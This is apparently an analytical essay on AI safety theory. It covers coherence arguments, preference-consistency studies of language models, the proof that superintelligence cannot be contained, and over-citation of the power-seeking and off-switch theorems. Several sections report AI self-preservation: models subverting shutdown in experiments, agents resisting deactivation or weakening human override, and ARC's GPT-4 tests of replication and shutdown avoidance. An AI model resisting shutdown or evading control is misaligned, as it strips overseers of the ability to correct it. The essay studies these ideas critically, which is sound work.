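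The case for closing gaps in an agent's preferences is stronger when chance is involved. Suppose an agent judges outcomes by two measures and prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good on both and better on at least one. It will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. The first adds 3 on one measure and subtracts 1 on the other, and the second does the reverse. The agent gains nothing if it would refuse both, but gains an average of 1 on each measure if it commits in advance to accepting either. It therefore has a reason to modify itself to act as if it were adding the two measures.

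But the example only rules out refusing both trades. Accepting the first alone gives averages of +1.5 and −0.5, which is neither better nor worse than accepting both, and the same is true of accepting the second alone. The agent can choose any of these three plans and weigh the measures differently next time. In this one problem, each plan is best under some fixed weighting of the two measures, so an observer could mistake the agent for an expected utility maximiser.

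Training might also remove the gaps. Developers often train language models with a reward model that scores every answer, so any two answers can be compared. However, Turner's objection applies here too. Reward shapes a network's behaviour, but the network need not adopt the reward model's ranking, so researchers have to measure whether training removes the gaps.

### How strong the pressure is

In a summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) by the philosopher Adam Bales, Riley Harris separates three claims that Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

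Against the second claim, Bales points out that nobody has a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a catastrophe, even one in a billion. This may seem unreasonable, but the agent does get a lower risk of catastrophe in return.

Bales also doubts that competition or training will remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank projects X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because traders seldom get the chance to exploit such cycles.

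Perfect consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utility exactly is intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail, and developers could put the same effort into making the agent better informed. That might protect it more, since fraudsters usually rely on false information, which works just as well on an agent with consistent preferences. Bales still expects some pressure towards consistency, especially in situations that an AI often faces and in which people would exploit it. This forecast is reasonable but much weaker than the original claim.

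### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

The third claim fails because any behaviour is consistent with coherence, a point that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made in 2018. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other. The agent that paid £3 to get back to A maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that series of swaps and 0 to everything else. A robot that twitches at random maximises one that rewards those twitches.

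This is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot be an expected utility maximiser, because the two claims use different sets of outcomes. If an outcome is a whole history, some utility function fits anything an agent does, so calling the agent an expected utility maximiser rules nothing out. If outcomes are things such as eggs and albums, the description does rule out some behaviour, but it no longer fits every agent that avoids dominated strategies. Those who use the theorem to predict AI behaviour need a limited set of outcomes and a reason to expect the AI to have complete preferences over them.

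*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior. For example, an AI that cares about clean rivers but keeps undoing its own work would get cleaner rivers by becoming more consistent, and it would then look more goal-directed. This argument is plausible for an agent that already cares about results in the world, but it gives no reason for a system without such goals to acquire them. It therefore can't establish by itself that advanced AI will have them.

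### Consistency in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models already have consistent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them answer "A" or "B". In the largest models, under 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. A single utility function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

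The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that forcing GPT-4o to choose had produced this result. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

The format matters because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. Those answers made up 48 to 100 per cent of all answers, depending on the model. Excluding them made the remaining stated preferences better predictors of forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But "depends" may only mean that the question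 lacks detail, so these answers can't all be counted as preferential gaps.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test closer to Thornley's extra dollar. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed for a given comparison if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of the time on average, although they ordered two versions of the same statement correctly in 97 per cent of direct comparisons. The table gives the pass rates of the models tested both with and without extended reasoning.

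| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version, which counts against the idea that consistency simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped most of these models but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Even a fall from 50 to 48 per cent between neighbouring versions counts as a failure in this test, but a model that ignores the improvements completely can pass. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its curves were notably flat, so part of its score may reflect indifference to the changes. It also wrote the variations of the statements, which might have given it an advantage.

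In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found more inconsistency in language models' answers than independent noise around one ranking could produce, even after controlling for wording and order. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

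A mixture of several consistent rankings, with one of them determining each answer, often predicted the choices better. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit was effectively a single ranking, so mixing can't explain the inconsistency there. Chawla and colleagues don't claim that the rankings exist as separate parts of the network.

Models look more consistent in some narrow economic tasks. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Llama models on gambles, and only the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both of the study's models of transitive choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which used investment portfolios, transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1. However, all but one of the open-weight models favoured whichever option came first, and adding an option could change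 how models chose among the others. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), models made numerical judgments from a person's description of their preferences. The paper reports that assigning each item one fixed dollar value could not reproduce those judgments.

A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of seven models' held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the sponsor's cause stayed the same and only some prompts urged the model to try harder, judges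 preferred the work from those prompts 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could vary the quality of their writing. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the offer had some effect, because their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful.

### What the theorem supports

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any agent, human or machine, whose preferences satisfy all four axioms. Money-pump arguments show that an agent with cyclic preferences risks losing things it values if others can exploit the cycle. Neither result shows that training will produce complete preferences. Current measurements do not settle whether it will, because forced choices hide gaps in preferences and the tests for those gaps use disputed criteria.

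An agent that satisfies every axiom could still want almost anything. For example, the delivery robot whose owner wanted to save electricity earned the most reward for being off. A robot that maximised the expected value of that reward would have coherent preferences and would immediately switch itself off.

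## The computability proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

Most of the theorems so far describe how an ideal agent would behave. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is about whether people can judge an agent before they run it. It uses computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate, to prove that no algorithm can work out, for every program, whether running it would harm humans. Such an algorithm could also work out whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

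### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for a program that counts down from 10 and stops, or for one that keeps adding 1 to a number. It is much harder for one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted since 1742, says that no such number exists. If the program ran for a year without stopping, that wouldn't settle the question, because it might stop the next day. Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If one did, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

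### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans and FALSE if it wouldn't. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and carries out two steps:

1. Run T on I, with no effect on the outside world.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

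HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops on I, so applying the checker to HaltHarm would show whether T stops. The checker would return TRUE if T is the countdown and FALSE if T keeps adding 1 forever. If T is the search through the even numbers, the checker would settle Goldbach's conjecture. A checker that worked for every program and input would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

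Any algorithm for judging harm must therefore give a wrong answer, or never finish, for at least one combination of program and input. The algorithm could still be right about nearly all the programs anyone wants to run.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, builds on this proof and finds an asymmetry in it. If harm means performing a specific forbidden operation, simulating a program for long enough will expose any harm it does. But if the program is safe and never stops, an observer who has only watched it run can never confirm that it is safe.

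The theorem also implies nothing about a single case. For one program and one input, either an algorithm that always returns TRUE or one that always returns FALSE is correct, though people may not know which. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable, as if the result applied to each such system separately.

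### From all programs to a superintelligence

To apply their theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any computation, that its inputs include every input such a computation could take, and that its programming language contains HarmHumans. They conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable".

A machine can meet all these conditions and still be easy to judge. Suppose a program runs whatever computation it receives, throws away the result and never calls HarmHumans. It is harmless on every input, and anyone can see this from its code. The assumptions therefore support a conclusion about judging all the programs the language can express, but not about every superintelligent machine.

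The paper also defines "containable" unusually. A control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A strategy that always stopped the machine would fail this definition, although most people would say it had contained the machine. The title therefore claims more than the theorem establishes. In its abstract, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, called "such containment" impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract is more careful and limits the claim to "total containment". The published version adds that approximate solutions may be possible, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

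### The same theorem for ordinary software

The proof does not depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is two lines long, and if HarmHumans is replaced with a command that deletes a file, the same proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will delete a file. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953, for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

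Engineers have always written software under this limitation. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't lead to nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn. This worry is reasonable, but it comes from how machine learning works and would be just as serious if the halting problem could be solved.

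### The headlines of January 2021

The Max Planck Society, whose Institute for Human Development employed two of the researchers, announced the result in a release headlined "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines". The release says calculations show that control would be "fundamentally impossible". *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, from IMDEA Networks, another co-author's institute, repeats the phrase. Further down, the Max Planck release says, much more accurately, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would produce harm.

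News outlets mostly repeated the headline claim. TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) did limit the claim to algorithms, but didn't explain that the theorem rules out only perfect ones. ScienceAlert summarised the scientists' verdict on whether people could control a superintelligence as "Almost definitely not". It argued that control requires simulating the superintelligence, and that people cannot simulate what they cannot comprehend. The paper does state that a harm-checker must simulate the program it is judging, but the proof doesn't use this claim, which is false for programs whose code plainly contains nothing harmful. The proof doesn't depend on human comprehension either. ScienceAlert's later version, *Calculations suggest it'll be impossible to control a super-intelligent AI*, mentions that people can tell whether some specific programs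 will halt, but keeps the broad headline.

Alfonseca himself was more cautious. In Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), he said that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". He added that if human-level AI never arrives, the theorem will become "just a theoretical exercise". That understates the theorem, which already applies to every general-purpose programming language.

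### Proving one program safe

In February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. That program's behaviour is entirely predictable, even though no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

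Such proofs also exist for nontrivial programs. Suppose a program reads a whole number, then repeatedly prints it and subtracts 1 until it reaches zero. The program has infinitely many possible inputs, but one argument covers them all, because the number falls by 1 each time and must eventually reach zero. CSER notes that researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, have proved that an entire operating system is correctly implemented.

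The main drawback is the labour, since each program needs its own proof and a change to the program may require a new one. For some programs, nobody knows how to write a proof. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is short and easy to read, but nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture. A proof also requires a precise definition of harm, which the theorem assumes.

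CSER argues that programs like this are rare because it takes deliberate effort to write code whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle's simulations partly support this. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, excluded those whose behaviour he could not establish, and found that about 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden operation. Watching for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. He also tested eight checkers, each against a program designed to do the opposite of what that checker predicted within a fixed time limit. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right. A low error rate on random programs is therefore weak evidence about programs written to defeat the checker.

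### Restricting the programs

A checker can also be perfect if it has to handle only certain kinds of program. Suppose a program receives no input after it starts and has only three bits of memory, including the record of which instruction comes next. It can then be in only eight states. If it has done no harm after eight steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same harmless steps forever.

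Every real computer has finite memory, so this method works for all of them in principle, but it soon becomes useless in practice as memory grows. For a computer with just 100 bits of memory, a checker that tested a billion steps a second could need 40 trillion years. Limiting how long the program can run makes checking easier, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly all of the allowed time on some programs. In the worst case, checking a program in advance saves almost no time compared with running it in isolation for the full period.

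*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) proposes that developers build AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network already meets this condition each time it runs, because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input is 20 bits long, a checker could test all of the roughly one million possible inputs. But a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits and about 10^308 possible versions, which is too many to test.

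Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it. A separate program, the judge, approves or rejects the output, and the system replaces a rejected output with a standard one that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but the system takes longer to run and loses some accuracy. The method also assumes that somebody has written a judge that correctly recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty.

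The guarantee can disappear when developers place a network inside a loop, as they do for an agent that keeps choosing actions until it decides it has finished. A counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee, but an agent limited to 1,000 steps will leave a 1,200-step task unfinished. Melo and colleagues also suggest a penalty that grows with time. If a task can earn at most 100 and the penalty after t steps is e^(0.1t), the penalty exceeds 100 after step 46, so the agent would do better to stop by then. The penalty is weaker than a counter because, as Turner argued about reward, a trained system need not pursue the objective its developers wrote down.

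Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but decidability also requires a limit on the inputs. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program T for n steps, does harm if T has stopped by then, and otherwise stops harmlessly. This program halts on every input, but it is harmless on every input only if T never stops, so deciding whether it is always safe would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues accept that a system guaranteed to halt can be checked but is not necessarily aligned, and that the check may take impossibly long.

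Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered restricted programs and rejected them as useless for superintelligence. They argued that problems such as epidemics and climate change require machines that use general programming languages and take the state of the world as input. CSER replied that an AI doesn't need to run arbitrary programs to solve such problems, and that designers could build one that doesn't. CSER is right that the theorem doesn't rule this out, but nobody has shown how much ability a superintelligence would lose under restrictions strict enough to permit a proof. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a similar position, accepting that some restricted systems may be easy to verify but doubting that any general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use.

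### Rejecting whatever the checker cannot verify

If a checker is allowed to reject some safe programs, it can avoid ever approving a harmful one, even when the programs are written in an unrestricted language. The simplest such checker rejects any program that contains the HarmHumans command anywhere in its code. This works if that command is the only way to do harm.

| Program | Harmful? | Verdict |
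|---|---|---|
| Print "I am not dangerous" | No | Approve |
| Run HarmHumans | Yes | Reject |
| If 1 = 2, run HarmHumans | No | Reject |
| Run HarmHumans if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample | Unknown | Reject |

This checker always finishes, because it only has to read the text. It errs only by rejecting safe programs, such as the one in the third row. The positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues considered unavoidable can therefore come entirely from such rejections. A deadline would address the objection of Rahwan, one of the co-authors, who told the press that a containment algorithm would be "unusable" because nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat. Its operators could treat the lack of an answer within an hour as a rejection, and would lose only the safe programs that take longer to verify.

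Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs such a cautious checker would approve, using every possible machine of a simple type. A checker that rejected any mention of the forbidden operation approved 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More sophisticated checkers approve more, but no checker that rejects every harmful program can approve every safe one. For any such checker, someone can write a program that searches for the checker's approval of that same program and does harm only if it finds it. Approval would make the program harmful, so the checker can never approve it, even though without approval the program is safe.

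People already accept that some harmless programs will be rejected in ordinary computing. The eBPF verifier lets an extension program run in the core of the Linux operating system only if it can prove the program safe. A programmer whose harmless extension is rejected can often rewrite it to pass, just as deleting the pointless condition from the third program in the table would get it approved. A trained neural network is harder to fix this way because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. Its developers may have to retrain it without knowing whether the next version will pass.

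## How the theorems came to be cited beyond their assumptions

News coverage exaggerated the containment proof and the argument about agents seizing their reward by leaving out the conditions each depends on. Researchers have done the same with the power-seeking theorem and the off-switch result, in papers meant for other researchers and sometimes when restating their own work.

### The wording of the 2021 paper

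Turner and colleagues presented the power-seeking theorem in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference abstract limits the results to Markov decision processes with certain symmetries. It also describes agents pursuing "the objectives we specify for them", where another version of the abstract has only "their objectives". The conference wording implies that an agent pursues the reward function its developers wrote, an assumption Turner later rejected.

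The discussion near the end of the paper is looser than the abstract. Turner and colleagues imagine an intelligent real-world agent that maximises average reward and begins to misbehave. Its designers might hope to switch it off, but such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

The corollary behind that sentence only counts how many permutations of the rewards favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown. The model contains no person who decides to press a switch, so the corollary does not imply that the agent would "stop us". An agent can also avoid shutdown by working so well that nobody wants to turn it off. *The Veto Variable* argues that a wide range of goals give an agent a reason to weaken people's power to override it, but leaves open whether the agent would do this by removing people, complying with them, becoming indispensable or influencing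 them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) adds the possibility that the agent gradually moves key industry off Earth. The theorem gives no reason to expect resistance rather than any of these.

The paper's conclusion is much more careful. Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power", and that they do not formally understand whether POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. But they also claim that many real-world environments have the symmetries that produce power-seeking incentives, an empirical claim they support with examples, such as a room with a vase and Pac-Man, rather than measurements. Someone could therefore quote the paper accurately to support either a bold or a modest reading.

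### The 2021 argument about the title

In 2021 Turner and a critic argued about the paper on an online forum for AI safety researchers. The critic had read the cautious conclusion but thought the title could still suggest that the paper proves a core argument for existential risk from AI, and advised people not to cite it as a formal proof of that argument. Turner replied that this advice had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He still agreed with it but saw no need to repeat it, because he had hedged his claims more carefully than most other authors he could recall, and he thought hedging can go too far.

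The critic also complained that the paper never gave a reasonably simple description of the environments it covers. The critic counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and offered a counterexample that resembles a car on a one-way street. Suppose five states are in a row and the fifth is shutdown. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move to the next, but it can never go back. The table gives each state's POWER for a perfectly patient agent with uniform rewards, and the share of reward permutations for which moving on is best.

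| State | POWER | Moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 (shutdown) | 0.50 | – |

Moving on always lowers the agent's POWER, because it leaves one fewer state within reach. Contrary to what the paper's title suggests, most reward functions still favour moving on in each of the first three states, because the highest remaining reward is probably further down the street.

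Turner answered that most reward functions still lead the agent to settle somewhere other than shutdown, which is true for four-fifths of the permutations here. He said his argument about actions applies only if the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. On the one-way street those sets overlap, because an agent that waits can still reach everything ahead of it. He agreed that the paper needed to explain this better, and the final version discusses such forks in the road.

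The critic also questioned the Pac-Man example. If a ghost moves at random, no policy can reach one particular final screen with certainty, because the screen shows where the ghost was. The critic argued that the theorem's similarity condition then fails. Pac-Man still has as much reason to avoid the ghost, but anyone who cites the theorem for this version of the game is over-reading it.

Turner was right that the text contains the necessary warnings. The critic worried about what people would repeat, and later texts partly support that worry.

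### The power-seeking theorem in later texts

Turner and Tadepalli began their 2022 abstract by summarising the 2021 result. They wrote that in fully observable environments, "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". This keeps two of the conditions, optimality and full observability, but omits the symmetries, which both knew about because they had helped write the 2021 paper. In the next sentence they warned that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, but they did not mention the symmetries.

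The 2021 paper left translating the theory from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. In his 2022 thesis, Turner wrote that the following chapter would do this: "we translate our theory from optimal policies to learned, real-world policies". His theorem about retargetable decision-makers does not assume optimality, but only evidence about training can show that it applies to a real trained policy.

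OpenAI brought the claim to a much wider audience in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a risk report published with the model in 2023. It wrote that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents", omitting the symmetries and the finite, fully observable setting. The sentence follows a broader informal claim that, for most possible objectives, the best plans involve power-seeking. Because it begins with "More specifically", a reader would naturally take the formal result for a precise version of the informal claim and apply both to GPT-4.

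OpenAI was explaining why it wanted to test for power-seeking. It gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. ARC let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself, then tested whether the resulting program, given a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. These results were preliminary, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. They also concerned only what GPT-4 could do, and a model that cannot gather resources might still have goals that would favour gathering them.

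Spyscape's *Does Artificial Power Corrupt Absolutely?*, an undated popular article about those tests, reports that many people consider power-seeking "an inevitable consequence of an AI's programming". The article attributes this to AIs seeking the optimal result for any task; for example, an AI told to play Pac-Man looks for the best strategy. Turner and colleagues also used Pac-Man but set aside the game's usual score.

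In philosophy, Thorstad's 2024 critique opens by describing the theorems as attempts to formalise the idea that "artificial agents are likely to be power-seeking", then argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. "Likely" fairly describes the informal idea, but the 2021 theorem counts permutations and contains no such probability.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, gives an argument for expecting power-seeking that doesn't rely on the theorem. The argument is based on how developers train models, so evidence about training can count for or against it.

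*The Veto Variable*, an August 2026 preprint by Aaron Clark, is one of the most careful and most recent restatements. Clark describes power-seeking as "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible", lists those settings, and adds, "We claim no more than that". But he makes a small mistake in describing one setting as "optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions", because the 2021 theorem requires symmetry in the environment. Rewards can follow any distribution, since the theorem counts over its permutations. If the distribution is also symmetric, the count becomes an ordinary probability, but the environment must still have the right structure.

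There is less evidence that the theorem has influenced policy. The 2024 proposal in *Science* to ban some long-term planning agents used the argument about reward instead, and kept that argument's main conditions. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote that some proposals then circulating in Washington seemed to rest on erroneous or unsound arguments about AI, but he did not trace any of them to his theorem. He also quoted a complaint from members of the US Congress that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential".

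### The off-switch result in later texts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot unsure of an action's value gains by deferring to a human who knows that value and decides perfectly. Stuart Russell, a coauthor, explains the result to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He then adds a cost for interrupting the human and a chance that she makes mistakes, which make the robot defer less. His popular book thus keeps the condition that the human decides perfectly, which some later research papers leave out of their opening pages.

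Russell's *Human Compatible* came out before the published power-seeking theorem and is part of its background. Turner and colleagues name Russell, Omohundro and Bostrom among those who hypothesised that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power. They cite the off-switch game, along with papers by Carey and by Milli and colleagues, for the worry that advanced agents will have incentives to resist deactivation. They do not mention there that the game's main result describes a robot with a reason not to resist.

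Agrawal and colleagues open their 2026 abstract by saying that, with a single agent, uncertainty about human preferences "naturally incentivizes agents to defer to human judgment". Their introduction calls uncertainty "a natural mechanism for maintaining AI corrigibility". The condition that the agent must believe the human is perfectly rational appears only in the next section, with a theorem about what happens when she is not. The robot in the earlier example, which expected an action to be worth 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, would act without asking if the human made softmax errors with β = 1. It is uncertain about her preferences but does not defer to her, so the abstract's general statement is false for it.

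The title *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) claims that safety needs uncertainty, but the off-switch theorem shows only that uncertainty is enough for deference under certain conditions. The claim is plausible for the game in the paper, where the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, because a robot that already knows those preferences learns nothing by asking. But Nayebi's robot defers because its designers reward it for waiting, whether or not it is uncertain about what people want.

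*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* calls the version of the game with private information more realistic because an AI may know more than its overseers. It also cites experiments in which language models subverted shutdown during unfinished tasks as a sign that shutdown resistance is "not merely a theoretical artifact". The experiments show that the behaviour exists, but not that it happens for the reasons in the formal models.

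### Twelve quotations

The table collects short quotations from these texts. The last four rows concern off-switch models and the rest concern power-seeking. The quotations are not a random sample, and several are included for their striking wording, so the table doesn't show how often authors over-read the theorems.

| Date | Text | Words | What the text claims | Conditions kept or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
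| 2021 | Turner and colleagues, discussion | "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible" | Agents that maximise average reward resist shutdown | Keeps optimality, drops the symmetries and the count over permutations |
| 2021 | Turner and colleagues, conclusion | "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power" | The theorem does not settle what superintelligence would do | Respects all of them |
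| 2022 | Turner and Tadepalli | "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power" | Seeking power is usually optimal in fully observable environments | Keeps optimality and full observability, drops the symmetries |
| 2022 | Turner | "we translate our theory from optimal policies to learned, real-world policies" | The theory extends to trained systems | Drops optimality without mentioning retargetability |
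| 2023 | OpenAI | "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents" | Seeking power is usually optimal | Keeps optimality, drops the symmetries and the finite, observable setting |
| 2024 | Thorstad | "artificial agents are likely to be power-seeking" | This is the idea the theorems try to formalise | Drops optimality, and "likely" replaces the count |
| Undated | Spyscape | "an inevitable consequence of an AI's programming" | Many people believe AI must seek power | Drops all of them |
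| 2026 | *The Veto Variable* | "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible" | Power-seeking is established in certain models | Keeps the limits and lists the settings |
| 2025 | *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* | "AI Safety Requires Uncertainty" | Safety is impossible without uncertainty | Drops the restriction to one kind of robot |
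| 2026 | Agrawal and colleagues | "a natural mechanism for maintaining AI corrigibility" | Uncertainty produces deference | Drops the rational human, then restores her in the next section |
| 2026 | *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* | "the agent may rationally avoid being shut down" | An agent that expects people to shut it down may avoid it | Keeps "may" and the condition that people suspect the agent |
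| 2026 | *The Veto Variable* | "under the calibration and human-rationality conditions of the off-switch literature" | Uncertain agents prefer to defer | Keeps sound beliefs and a rational human |

### Three changes of wording

People who cite these theorems often replace "optimal" with "advanced" or "intelligent". Turner and colleagues went in the other direction, choosing optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise highly intelligent agents. That is a normal step in building a model, but applying the results to intelligent agents requires evidence that those agents behave almost optimally. Outperforming humans is not enough evidence. Chess programs beat every human player, yet nobody knows what optimal play is from the opening position.

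Writers citing the theorems turn "most reward functions" into "likely". This is valid only if every permutation of the rewards is equally likely to describe the agent's goal, and developers do not choose goals that way. Claims about "most" reward functions also cannot simply be combined. If 60 per cent of reward functions favour staying switched on and 60 per cent favour collecting resources, as few as 20 per cent may favour both. In a footnote on their rankings of POWER, Turner and colleagues warn that two inequalities can each hold for most distributions without most distributions satisfying both.

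Finally, readers take the claim that an agent has an incentive to do something as a prediction that it will do it. Suppose a task is worth 100 to an agent and there is a 10 per cent chance that people will cancel it, which lowers the task's expected value by 10. If the effort and risk of disabling the off switch amount to a loss of 15, the agent would be better off without the switch but has no reason to disable it. Clark calls this "a regret" as opposed to an incentive, and writes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Even an agent with a real incentive may not act on it. In a forum debate about power-seeking, one commenter described a programming agent that understands the argument for taking over the world but keeps writing code because its training shaped it to do that.

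### Why the conditions disappear

Reading only titles and abstracts cannot fully explain why people omitted the theorems' conditions. The 2021 abstract mentions the symmetries prominently, but OpenAI left them out, and so did Turner and Tadepalli, who knew the whole paper. Both kept "optimal" and "most reward functions", which fit easily into a sentence. Explaining which symmetries an environment needs takes a paragraph, so the critic's request for a simpler description seems sensible.

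Saving space is a weaker reason for leaving out the conditions of the off-switch result, because Clark fits the two main ones into a single phrase in his abstract. Agrawal and colleagues may have had another reason for their wording. Their main finding, that robots which defer individually can stop deferring as a group, sounds more surprising if individual deference seems to follow naturally from uncertainty.

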